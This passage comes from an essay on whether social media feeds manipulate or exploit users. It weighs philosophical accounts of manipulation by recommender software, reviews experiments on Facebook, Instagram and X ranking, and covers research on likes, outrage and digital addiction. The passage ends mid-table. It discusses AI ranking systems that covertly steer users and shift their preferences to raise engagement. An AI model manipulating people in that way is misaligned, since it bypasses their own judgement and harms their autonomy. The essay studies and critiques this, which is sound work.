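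Jongepier and Wieland argue that companies and political campaigns that manipulate people online wrong them by using them as "a mere means". They prefer this explanation to one based on harm because it does not depend on bad consequences. On their view, if the company's practice is manipulative, it could wrong the nurse even on a night when she switched the app off and went to bed.

### Consent, free services and unfair gain

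The nurse accepted the company's terms of service when she signed up. On the account Kerstein discusses, consent is voluntary if nobody coerces the person into giving it, and informed if she understands how someone will use her and for what purposes. If the terms clearly explain that the company records what she watches, and she reads them, she may have consented to supplying data, but that is not consent to software that exploits her habits at bedtime.

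People can also consent to being steered, as the baker did. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the similar example of someone who asks a recommender to influence her to learn more mathematics.

Even voluntary, informed consent may not prevent a person from being just used. Kerstein discusses a case in which a rich man offers to pay for a poor mother's children to attend excellent schools if she becomes his personal slave. She understands the offer, and he does not threaten to make her worse off than if they had never met. Many people still think he would be just using her, because he would be taking unfair advantage of her poverty.

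Exploitation is usually defined as taking unfair advantage of someone, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation*. It can leave the victim worse off, but it can also benefit both sides. According to the encyclopedia, most philosophers think that an exchange that benefits both sides is still exploitative if it is unfair. That a platform is free and people enjoy it therefore does not show that it treats them fairly.

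Suppose the app is worth $20 a month to the nurse and the lost sleep costs her $5, so she is $15 better off than she would be with no app. If autoplay were off by default, the app would be worth $19 to her and she would lose no sleep, so the company's choice of default leaves her $4 worse off. People who say the company benefits her and people who say it harms her can both be right, because the first group is comparing her situation with having no app and the second with having the app with autoplay off.

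A defender of the company can argue that it had no duty to offer the nurse an app. If offering nothing would be permissible, it is hard to see how making an offer she accepts and benefits from could be worse. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* discusses this puzzle and argues that people's consent is morally valid in many standard cases of supposed exploitation, so many of these exchanges may not be wrong. The argument has some force against the claim that free services are inherently exploitative. It is less persuasive about the autoplay default, which the nurse did not choose when she chose the app.

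Whether the company takes too much also depends on how the gains are divided. Revenue per user does not show this division, because it leaves out the company's costs and what the service is worth to its users. Even with better figures, a critic would need a standard of fairness to call the company's share unfair.

### Whether software can manipulate

Manipulation is influence that steers people without regard to their own reasons, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. Many think a manipulator must intend the influence. On that view, an algorithm manipulates people only in a loose sense, and the real manipulators are the people who designed it to affect others.

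Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a summary of a paper by Pepp and colleagues, offers a counterexample. An engineer at Instagram builds software to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest people. The software learns to show far-right videos calling for insurrection, paired with advertisements for guns. Some viewers like the videos, while others find them repulsive but cannot look away. The engineer had no idea this would happen, so if the software manipulates these viewers, it does so without anyone behind it intending it to.

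Someone who thinks only people manipulate can reply that the intention need not be so specific. Carroll and colleagues cite Baron's view that a manipulator need only intend to achieve an aim and be reckless about how. A company that wants more viewing and does not care how its software gets it could meet that condition. This reply works for companies that ignore obvious risks, but not for an engineer who took reasonable care and was surprised by the result.

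Klenk, in *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online*, argues that the software itself can manipulate. His definition has two conditions:

- The manipulator aims to get someone to do something by a certain method.
- The manipulator disregards whether the method reveals any reasons the person has for doing it.

By this definition, a school manipulates its pupils when it puts healthy food where they will notice it first. The pupils have good reasons to eat the food, but the arrangement gets them to choose it without showing them those reasons. Manipulation in this sense doesn't require lying or harm. Klenk considers it somewhat worse than persuasion, other things being equal, but not always wrong.

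Klenk argues that software built to maximise engagement meets both conditions. It aims at clicks or viewing time, and that aim displaces any aim of revealing reasons. Revealing a reason may sometimes be the most effective way to get a click, but the software would then reveal it only because it worked. Klenk answers the objection that software has no real intentions by saying it is enough that we can describe its behaviour as having aims. He adds that software finds correlations, such as that people in their late twenties often like travel, but probably cannot grasp what a reason is, in which case it cannot aim to reveal reasons.

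In the first condition, Klenk counts software as having an aim if its behaviour looks goal-directed, but in the second, considerate-looking behaviour would not be enough to show a regard for reasons. Suppose engineers trained a feed on whether people said, a day later, that each video had been worth their time. It might learn to avoid videos like the nurse's. Klenk could answer that learning what people approve of is different from showing them reasons. But then the software manipulates both the baker and the nurse, and we cannot tell which of them has a complaint just by calling it manipulative.

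Pepp and colleagues give a narrower account of manipulation that does not require intentions. On their view, influence is manipulative only if it tends to bypass people's rational decision-making and that tendency helps to explain why the influence occurs. They contrast Instagram's software with a stranger in a restaurant who looks like a recovering drinker's former partner. The resemblance makes the drinker want to get drunk, but that effect does not explain why the stranger looks that way. The software shows people videos partly because the videos keep them watching against their better judgement.

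The nurse's case fits this account if the software picked the video because its opening makes people keep watching before they have decided to, but not if it picked the video because people like her enjoy the series. Viewing times would be equally long in either case. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, objects that researchers often cannot explain the output of a complex learning system, which makes Pepp and colleagues' test hard to apply.

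### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues identify four features that definitions of manipulation by AI systems draw on, but do not settle on one definition. They also discuss how researchers might measure each feature.

Carroll and colleagues use "incentive" much as *Agent Incentives* does, to mean a way to gain reward by influencing a person. The nurse's app has an obvious incentive to keep her watching. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a recommender draws people into a long series of videos and they keep watching because they have already invested so much time. Having an incentive does not show that a system acts on it.

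They use "intent" to mean that we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect its objective. They do not mean that it has a mind, and they stress that designers remain responsible for what it does. The condition excludes a program that keeps the nurse awake by making a random choice while trying things out. Intent would be easier to establish if the program changed its choices when they stopped keeping people awake.

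Covertness is the degree to which a person does not know how the system is trying to change her. The nurse can see the countdown, but she does not know why the software picked that video. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably requires some covertness. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and accepts it, and coercion if she knows about it but does not accept it. Neither term fits if the nurse has read exactly how autoplay works, wishes it would stop, and gives in because she is tired. The app has not coerced her, since she could still turn it off, but she has hardly accepted its influence either.

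On one proposal, an action harms someone if she would have been better off overall without it. By this test, and using the invented figures, the default setting harms the nurse but the app as a whole does not. Not every definition requires harm, however. For example, a form that registers people as organ donors unless they object may manipulate them for a good purpose.

### Risk to autonomy

Graff avoids the dispute about intentions by asking when influence is wrongful, whether or not it counts as manipulation. Philosophers disagree about whether companies have intentions, and companies' public statements are poor evidence of intentions because companies control what they say. Individual employees may not foresee the combined effects of their decisions. Attributing intentions to an algorithm is even more controversial.

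Graff holds that influence is wrongful if it predictably risks undermining someone's autonomy and the influencer could refrain from it, unless something outweighs the wrong. Graff compares the influencer to a housing company whose building collapses on its tenants. The company is at fault if it neglected the building, even though it did not want anyone to get hurt. Exposing people to asbestos is likewise wrong even if we never learn who became ill from it.

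For Graff, autonomy requires that people can act for good reasons and that their choices fit their longer-term commitments. Fake news undermines the first condition by giving people false reasons. A feed can undermine the second even when it offers a genuine reason. Graff imagines a woman who has decided to spend her evenings learning French. Her feed shows friends' parties until she feels insecure, then an advertisement for a concert. She may enjoy the concert, but if this keeps happening, she will never learn French. The feed could also show the advertisement when she already felt insecure. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported that, according to a leaked Facebook document, the company could detect when teenagers felt "stressed" or "defeated". Facebook denied using this ability to target advertisements.

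The nurse is committed to her morning shift, and the app appeals to her when she is tired. One late night would not affect her autonomy much, but the software will repeat the appeal every night that it works. If the company could have predicted this, then on Graff's view it wrongs her, even though nobody there thought about sleep.

A novelist who ends each chapter on a cliffhanger also predictably keeps readers awake. Graff answers that feeds target individual weaknesses in a way ordinary influences do not. *Online manipulation* likewise lists personalisation, opacity and lack of user control among the factors that can make manipulation more effective or worse. A novel is the same for every reader, and readers turn the pages themselves. Still, these are differences of degree, and Graff does not claim to give a precise test for when a risk to autonomy becomes wrongful.

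The accounts give different results for the nurse and the baker:

| Account | The nurse | The baker |
|---|---|---|
| Only people manipulate | The company does, if it intended such effects or was reckless | Nobody does |
| Klenk | The software manipulates her | The software manipulates her, without harm |
| Pepp and colleagues | The software does, if it picked the video because it bypasses her judgement | Nobody does |
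| Carroll and colleagues | Incentive and harm, some covertness, uncertain intent | Perhaps an incentive, but no harm and little covertness |
| Graff | The company wrongs her, if the risk was predictable | Nobody wrongs her |

### Evidence for each claim

The easiest claim to establish is that users supply what a platform needs, because records of what a system collects and contracts for selling posts can show it directly. Engineers could measure how much the platform depends on a group of users by retraining a model without that group's reactions and checking how much worse it predicts everyone else's.

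Showing that a platform steers its users requires comparing what they do with what they would otherwise have done. Long viewing times with autoplay on are not enough, because a student who watches ten lectures in a row might have watched them all anyway. A company could make the comparison with an A/B test that turns autoplay off for one group. To show that the platform also changes what people want, researchers would have to follow both groups for longer and measure their preferences as well as their viewing.

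Evidence that people watch more doesn't show that they are worse off. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they want to spend on a platform next month and, after a change, whether they approve of it. The answers would help distinguish the nurse from the baker, though someone would still have to decide which wishes a platform should respect. A charge of exploitation also requires evidence about how the company and its users divide the gains, and what alternatives the users have.

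A charge of disregard depends more on what happened inside the company. The most useful evidence would be records of what staff measured before they turned autoplay on, which risks they knew about, and whether they rejected a safer version because it reduced viewing. Companies hold most of these records and, as Carroll and colleagues note, have little reason to publish proof that their own systems manipulate people.

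## Whether feeds change what people think and do

Researchers have tested the effects of feeds by altering what people see on Facebook, Instagram and X. In most of these experiments, they randomly chose who got the altered feed, as companies do in A/B tests. The results can show whether people behaved differently and whether the difference helped the platform, but it is much harder to tell whether people came to want different things.

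Suppose a woman clicks on 10% of the political posts she sees, and her feed goes from 20 political posts in every 100 to 80. Her political clicks rise from 2 to 8 per 100 posts, although she likes politics no more than before. If a month of this feed also raises her click rate to 20%, her political clicks rise to 16. To isolate the change in her click rate, a researcher would have to show her the same mix of posts before and after that month. If 50 of every 100 posts were political, she would click on 5 before and 10 after.

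### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

The largest test of ranking took place during the 2020 US election. Guess and colleagues (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023), in cooperation with Meta, gave some consenting users of Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed (newest posts first) for three months, while others kept the ranked feed. Around 40,000 volunteers took part, according to a reposted press report (*Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds*, 2023).

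People with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on both platforms and were less active there. Political posts and posts from untrustworthy sources made up a larger share of their feeds on both platforms, while their Facebook feeds had less uncivil language and more content from politically moderate friends. But surveys found no measurable effect on their attitudes. According to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views*, they ended up no more or less polarised than other users.

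Related experiments from the same collaboration had similar results, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* Researchers reduced the posts people saw from like-minded sources in one experiment and removed reshared posts in another. Neither change altered political attitudes.

Removing recommendations changed people's political attitudes little, as sceptics had predicted, but it did reduce their use of the apps. That fall is good evidence that ranking serves the company by keeping people on the apps for longer. It doesn't show that ranking had changed what people wanted, because a chronological feed may just be worse at finding posts they already like.

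Researchers dispute what the experiment compared. Facebook used its emergency "break the glass" measures during the experiment. In a 2024 letter to the journal Science, Bagchi and colleagues argued that such measures had reduced misinformation in the ranked feed, and that readers of the study could therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's usual algorithm protects people from misinformation.

The objection matters most for the finding about untrustworthy sources, because the chronological feed may have looked worse only in comparison with a ranked feed that had unusually few such sources. It matters less for the fall in use, because if the emergency measures made the ranked feed less engaging, as Facebook's earlier trials suggest they might have, the experiment would have understated how much ranking normally increases use. The finding on attitudes is harder to judge. If Facebook's ordinary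 feed divides people more than the one it ran that winter, the experiment could have missed that effect.

The company has also kept changing the feed since then, so the 2020 results come from a version of the feed that no longer exists. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports one such change.

### Emotional posts on Facebook

Facebook had run a much larger experiment in January 2012, without telling the people in it. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes how the company altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people for a week. Software classed a friend's post as positive if it contained at least one positive word, and negative if it contained at least one negative word. For one group, each positive post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out whenever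 the person loaded the feed. A second group lost negative posts in the same way. Two control groups lost a similar number of posts chosen at random.

Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Among people who saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06. About 620,000 participants posted something that week, writing some 200 words each on average, so a typical person who saw fewer positive posts would have written one fewer positive word about every five weeks.

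Kramer and colleagues call this emotional contagion and argue that people were not just copying their friends' wording, because hiding negative posts also made people write more positively. But word counts are a rough measure of emotion. The software would class "not happy" as positive, and someone whose friends seem subdued may write more soberly out of tact without feeling sadder.

The experiment also measured how much people wrote, which is more relevant to the platform's interests. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words in total than the control group, and people who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.3% fewer. Facebook had run the experiment partly to learn whether emotional posts were more engaging, and on this measure they were. Hiding positive posts reduced writing more than hiding negative ones, which doesn't fit the common assumption that platforms gain mainly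 from making people miserable. But writing is only one kind of engagement, and a post that makes someone write less might still make her scroll for longer.

The experiment became notorious because nobody had asked the participants whether they wanted to take part. Facebook treated their acceptance of its data policy as informed consent. Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote in an expression of concern that the company might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out, though as a private company it didn't have to follow the federal rules on human research.

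Other researchers looked for contagion without altering anyone's feed. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, observed Twitter users for a week and cite the ethical problem as a reason for not intervening. Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, found that rain changed the emotional tone of people's Facebook status messages and those of their friends in cities where it wasn't raining. The friends could not have been reacting to their own weather, so some of the mood probably passed between them. This supports the idea that moods spread online, but it concerns the influence of friends rather than of ranking systems, which could strengthen or weaken the effect by choosing whose posts people see.

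### Hostile political posts on X

Removing a whole ranking system changes many things at once, so other effects could hide the harm from one kind of post. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues therefore left X's algorithm running and moved only hostile political posts, without the company's help. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the "For You" feed and sent it to the researchers' server. There, a language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democracy, including support for violence, support for undemocratic candidates, and opposition to working with the other party. A post with at least four signs counted as hostile.

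In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users who identified as Democrats or Republicans completed the study. The first three days served as a baseline. Over the next seven days, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some people and inserted extra ones for others, while control groups kept their original feeds. Participants rated how warmly they felt towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees.

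People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. This gives a sense of scale but could mislead, because the long-term rise has persisted and nobody knows whether these shifts lasted beyond the survey the following day. The estimates are also imprecise. For people who saw fewer hostile posts, the data are consistent with a shift of anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees.

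Moods changed too, but only briefly. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale and their sadness nearly 4 points lower. People who saw more rated both higher by similar amounts. When Piccardi and colleagues asked participants after the experiment how they had felt over the whole week, they found no significant differences. Almost three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

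Whether hostile posts also help the platform is less certain. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on visits, time spent, likes or reposts, and conclude that any effect would be small. The repost figures leave that conclusion in doubt. People who saw extra hostile posts reposted 1.07% of what they saw, compared with 0.52% in their control group, and people who saw fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. Because even a doubling was not statistically significant, the experiment cannot rule out changes that a company would care about.

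They also found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. A feed that ranks by engagement would therefore promote both kinds of political post, which helps to explain how it could spread hostility without favouring it. If the finding holds more widely, X could replace hostile posts with moderate political ones and lose little engagement, which suggests that hostility is a side effect of the feed.

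The experiment does not show that anyone's tastes changed. Someone who feels colder towards the other party has changed their attitude, but may or may not want more hostile posts. The extension also worked only in a desktop browser, and the researchers excluded people with little political content in their feeds.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Most people in the 2020 Meta study had already used a ranked feed for years. If a ranked feed has a lasting effect when people first use it, removing it later might produce no change. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, could test this because X lets users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. In summer 2023 they recruited American users through the survey company YouGov, randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.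 Of the 4,965 who finished, about a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Some people therefore switched to the ranked feed, others switched away from it, and the rest kept the feed they already had.

The two switches had asymmetrical effects. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between people who switched feeds and people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

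| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
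| Followed a political activist's account | +2.3 | −0.7 |

All the effects of switching on are statistically significant except the last, which falls just short. None of the effects of switching off are significant. The group that switched off was about three times as large as the group that switched on, so the study would probably have detected a reversal of the same size. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that such deeper identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

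Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed people posts from conservative activists they had not followed before, and some began following those activists. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so switching the algorithm off does not remove them. When the researchers checked chronological feeds, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for people who had never switched. A similar comparison before the experiment had shown no such difference.

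People who choose a chronological feed may also be unusual. On average they were slightly older and better educated, and they used X more for news. The asymmetry remained when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on such traits. They could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, which might affect both the choice of feed and the reaction to it.

The algorithm worked by the platform's standards, raising a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations among people who switched it on. The posts it chose had almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. It is less clear how X would gain from the change in opinions. The change might reflect a preference of the owner, Elon Musk, but an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing posts in 2016, long before he bought the company. Or conservative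 posts might attract the reactions that the system counts. Gauthier and colleagues could not test these explanations, because they could change which feed people used but not what the algorithm was optimising.

The results also don't show which part of the new feed changed people's minds. Conservative posts rose only from 14.6% to 17.1% of what people saw. Posts from news organisations fell far more, from 26.7% to 11.3%, while posts from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. People may have responded to what the algorithm added, what it removed, or both.

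Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that a feed changed what people want, because people chose to follow the new accounts and kept following them. A simpler explanation, though, is that the feed introduced people to commentators they would always have enjoyed. The results seem to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to establish this, and those groups were probably already more receptive to conservative views.

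### Likes and the timing of posts

Feeds also affect people who post, because posts that reach more readers can attract more approval. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) asked whether people respond to likes as laboratory animals respond to food. A rat that can press a lever whenever it chooses presses faster if food has been coming more often, because it would miss more food by waiting.

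Their model treats a post as a press of the lever. Posting again too soon takes a lot of effort, while waiting means missing likes, and people adjust their timing as they learn how many likes to expect. A simple formula with the same shape is:

cost of waiting t hours = C ÷ t + R × t

C is the effort of posting, and R is the average rate of likes. The best wait before posting, t, is the square root of C ÷ R. If C is 36 and R is 1, the best wait is 6 hours. If R rises to 4, the best wait falls to 3 hours.

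Lindström and colleagues tested their learning model on the posting histories of 2,039 Instagram users and 2,127 people on three forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. The model explained the timing of posts better than one without learning for about 70% of the Instagram users. Instagram users waited about 18% less time between posts, or roughly eight hours less, when their recent rate of likes was high for them than when it was low. On the forums, the wait was 8% to 18% shorter.

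These histories cannot prove that likes caused the faster posting. Someone on holiday may take more and better photographs, so her posts and likes both increase. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post humorous images whenever they wanted for 25 minutes. Each post received between 0 and 9 likes during one half of the session and between 10 and 19 during the other. People waited 10.9% longer between posts when they were getting fewer likes. The effect is fairly modest, given that posts received about three times as many likes in one half as in the other, and a 25-minute session with strangers is a poor guide to how people respond to likes from friends over years.

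More frequent posting serves a platform, which needs new material to rank. But the results can be explained without assuming that anyone acquired a new desire. People probably wanted approval before they joined Instagram, and learned there how often posting would bring it. Likes also had little influence on one group of users in the data, and people with many Instagram followers seemed to value each like less.

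### Approval and later outrage

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues asked whether approval also changes what people say. They trained software to recognise moral outrage, such as blaming someone for a wrong and wanting to see them punished, and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Half the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court. The others, who were generally less political, had tweeted about a passenger whom United Airlines had dragged off an overbooked plane.

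When people received twice their usual number of likes and shares for outraged tweets, they expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day. Someone who would have posted 40 outraged tweets would post about 41. Brady and colleagues point out that a small daily effect can add up, particularly for politicians with large followings. However, the effect was smaller for people who had been on Twitter longer, so multiplying 2% by the number of days someone has used it would overstate the total.

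Two experiments, each with 120 people, used an imitation of Twitter to test what causes people to post outrage. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from what they took to be a new network, then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. They had an incentive to collect as many likes as possible. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes, and participants chose them more often over time. The tweets they had scrolled through also affected their first choice. When most of those tweets were outraged, participants favoured posting an outraged one by odds of about five to one.

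In the second experiment, some people received more likes for neutral tweets, and they learned to choose those instead. This matters for deciding who or what is responsible for outrage online, because people's sensitivity to approval pushes them towards whichever posts attract it, angry or not. A ranking system affects which posts attract approval by deciding how many people see each one. A company could therefore make its users angrier without intending to, if it promoted posts for their engagement and outraged posts attracted more of it.

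The study measured what people wrote, not what they felt. Brady, Luo and colleagues later asked Twitter users how outraged they had been when they wrote particular messages, and asked other people to judge the writers' outrage from the same messages. The judges consistently inferred more outrage than the writers reported, so some of the anger people learn to express may be partly for show. In the two experiments, participants had been told to pursue likes, so their choices show that they understood what the audience rewarded, but not that they had come to enjoy being angry.

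### Why changes in wants are hard to measure

Most of these experiments lasted between a week and three months, and the laboratory ones lasted an hour or less. Tastes that take years to form would barely have begun to change in that time. Participants had also usually used ranked feeds for a long time before the study, so any early effect would already be present in both groups.

These trials also measure only what happens when one reader moves to a different feed while everyone else stays on the old one. A reader given a chronological feed still sees posts by people who have learned from the ranked feed what attracts approval. The European parties that said Facebook's 2018 change had made them more negative would have kept writing attacks, whatever order that reader saw them in. Changing everyone's feed could have a much larger effect, because it would also change what people write. It could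 also have a smaller one, if people adapted and found other ways to get attention.

Finally, outsiders cannot change a ranking system's objective. Guess and colleagues needed Meta's cooperation to change anyone's ranking, and independent researchers studying X had to use a setting the company already offered or rearrange posts its algorithm had already picked. None of them could train one ranking system to look a day ahead and another to look a month ahead, then compare their users. A company could do this by assigning users at random to the two systems for a year, then giving everyone the same varied feed for a week and checking whether the two groups made different choices. If they did, the company would still have to ask users whether they welcomed the change.

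The results above come from Facebook, Instagram, X and smaller forums, and they may not apply elsewhere. Gauthier and colleagues call for tests of what happens when an algorithm is switched on at other platforms. Such a test would be especially useful on TikTok, because its users rely so heavily on recommendations. Audits of TikTok with automated accounts show how its feed responds to a user, but they can't show whether the feed changes a user's tastes, because automated accounts have none. On Reddit, researchers would also have to separate the effects of personalised ranking from those of votes and moderators.

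### Which simulated predictions people have tested

These experiments are relevant to some of the simulations' assumptions about people, but they provide almost no evidence about whether ranking software would learn to do what the simulations predict.

| Claim in the simulations | Evidence from these experiments on people |
|---|---|
| What a feed shows people changes what they choose later | Partly supported. X users followed more conservative accounts after switching the algorithm on, but they may only have discovered accounts they would always have liked |
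| Posts from the other side make people more partisan | Disputed. Piccardi and colleagues cite one field experiment in which exposure to the other side reduced polarisation and another in which it increased it |
| Software with a longer horizon shifts people's tastes further | Not tested. Nobody varied the horizon |
| Repeated selection among short-sighted programs favours those that change their users | Not tested. This would require a company's records of its A/B tests |
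| Changing people's tastes makes them more engaged | Not tested. Engagement and conservative opinions both rose on X, but nobody showed that the change in opinions caused the rise in engagement |

The ranked feed on X could have raised engagement simply by showing more entertaining posts, and changed some opinions as a by-product. To show that a platform changes people in order to use them, researchers would have to find that people whose tastes had shifted became more valuable to the platform as a result, and that the software would have chosen different posts if the shift had not made them more valuable.

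## Whether people use feeds against their own judgement

Someone can spend two hours on a feed because she enjoys it, or because she meant to stop after ten minutes and kept going. The claim that platforms benefit while making their users worse off is stronger if people often stay longer than they intended, and economists have tried to measure how often this happens.

### Habits, lapses and disorders

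People use "addiction" to mean a habit, a self-control problem or compulsive use. Economists say a person has a habit when using something now makes her use more of it later. A habit can be harmless, as when practice makes playing the piano more fun. A self-control problem is a gap between what a person would choose in advance and what she does when the time comes. The nurse who planned to watch one episode and watched until one in the morning had a self-control problem that night, whether or not she has a habit. If this keeps happening even though she has decided she wants to watch less, her use is compulsive.

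A diagnosis of addiction requires more than using a feed against one's own judgement. *Digital addiction*, a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), explains that a person with a behavioural addiction has trouble controlling the behaviour and persists despite harmful consequences. It reports that the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction. The World Health Organization also recognises a gaming disorder. Neither body's manual includes an addiction to social media, according to *Relationships between Depression, Fear of Missing Out and Social Media Addiction*, and researchers have not agreed on whether to call it excessive, pathological or problematic use. The lack of a diagnosis doesn't prove that the condition doesn't exist, because classifications change, and until 2013 the American manual classed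 gambling as a problem of impulse control rather than an addiction.

Economists define addiction as habit combined with self-control problems, so their estimates measure overuse rather than illness. By their definition, a person could be mildly addicted to a feed that does her no serious harm but takes twenty minutes a day more than she would like.

### Bonuses and time limits

The most detailed estimate comes from an experiment in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song 2021). In spring 2020, the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Participants installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their Android phones. They averaged 153 minutes a day, including 44 minutes in browsers, so the total is only loosely a measure of social media use.

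To measure habit, the researchers paid a random quarter of the participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, this group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than other participants, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. This suggests a habit, because without one, people should have returned to their old level as soon as the payments stopped.

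To measure self-control problems, the researchers let a random 60% of participants set daily time limits on each app, which took effect the next day. When someone reached a limit, the app closed, and most people who wanted more time had to wait for it or could not get it at all. Nobody paid them to set limits. People who always stuck to their plans would have no use for such a tool, but 89% set limits tight enough to restrict them, and 78% still had such limits at the end. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

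People wanted the tool because they foresaw some of their lapses, but they did not foresee all of them. Participants with neither the bonus nor the limits underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their past use. Participants also correctly predicted that the bonus would have a lasting effect, but they did little to act on their understanding of habit. Someone who knew that cutting down gets easier with practice should have started before the payments began. The researchers calculate that fully forward-looking people would have cut their use by 16 minutes a day in advance, but participants cut theirs by about 2 minutes a day in the last ten days before the payments.

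Allcott and colleagues conclude that self-control problems cause 31% of use. They start from the 24 minutes a day that the limits removed in the first three weeks, and assume that this was all the use that temptation directly caused. Habit then adds to it. From the way the effect of the bonus faded, they estimate that one extra minute a day raises use by 0.34 minutes a day in the next three weeks and 0.10 in the three weeks after that, which comes to about 0.49 over all later periods. Those added minutes strengthen the habit as well, so the long-run effect is roughly:

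24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

This is 31% of 153 minutes. The direct effect alone is about 16% of use, so including habit roughly doubles the estimate. Habit is the less certain part of the calculation. According to the model, the effect of the limits should have grown over the twelve weeks as people's habits weakened, but it shrank slightly. The researchers suggest that people may have lost some motivation to keep their limits, or that habits respond differently to limits and to payments.

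Other features of the experiment could make the estimate too high or too low. It took place early in the pandemic, when people were using their phones more. The researchers guided participants through setting limits, and think the tool would have had less effect without this help. Participants also spent about half of the time they freed up on other phone apps. But when the researchers weighted the sample to look more like American adults, the estimated effect of self-control problems rose.

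The 31% figure is a share of minutes, not of people. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Asked about their phones in general, 42% said they were using them the right amount. Crook's argument that feeds work against their users is therefore more plausible for some people than for others.

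### Well-being after people cut down

If much of this use is a mistake, people should feel better when they use less, and in the 2020 experiment they did, but only slightly. The bonus raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. The limits raised it by 0.04, too small to distinguish from no effect. People reported concentrating better and being less distracted, but their happiness, satisfaction with life, depression and anxiety did not clearly change.

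Other trials have asked people to give up a platform completely. According to the 2026 brief, four weeks without Facebook raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations in a study published in 2020. In a 2025 study, an additional five weeks without Facebook or Instagram raised a similar index by about 0.05. If well-being follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.09 would move someone in the middle of a group of 100 people up about four places, and 0.05 would move them up two. Allcott and colleagues put the 0.09 effect at 25–40% of the effect of psychological treatments such as self-help and group training.

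These are averages, so a minority could have benefited more. They could also overstate the benefit, because participants knew they had stopped and may have expected to feel better. Giving up a platform also removes both messages from friends and everything the ranking system selects, so the trials can't show which was affecting people.

Overuse also doesn't show that people would be better off without the product. The nurse, for example, lost sleep to autoplay but was better off with the app than without it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost each user about $4.62 over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across the United States. They also cite estimates that a single platform can be worth from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year to American users. These valuations usually depend on how much a person would have to be paid to leave a platform while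 everyone else stayed.

### Why people might pay to have everyone leave

That condition matters a great deal. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, and varied what the other students would do. In the last version, each student chose whether all the participating students at their university, including themselves, would leave. The table shows the average answers of 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

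| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
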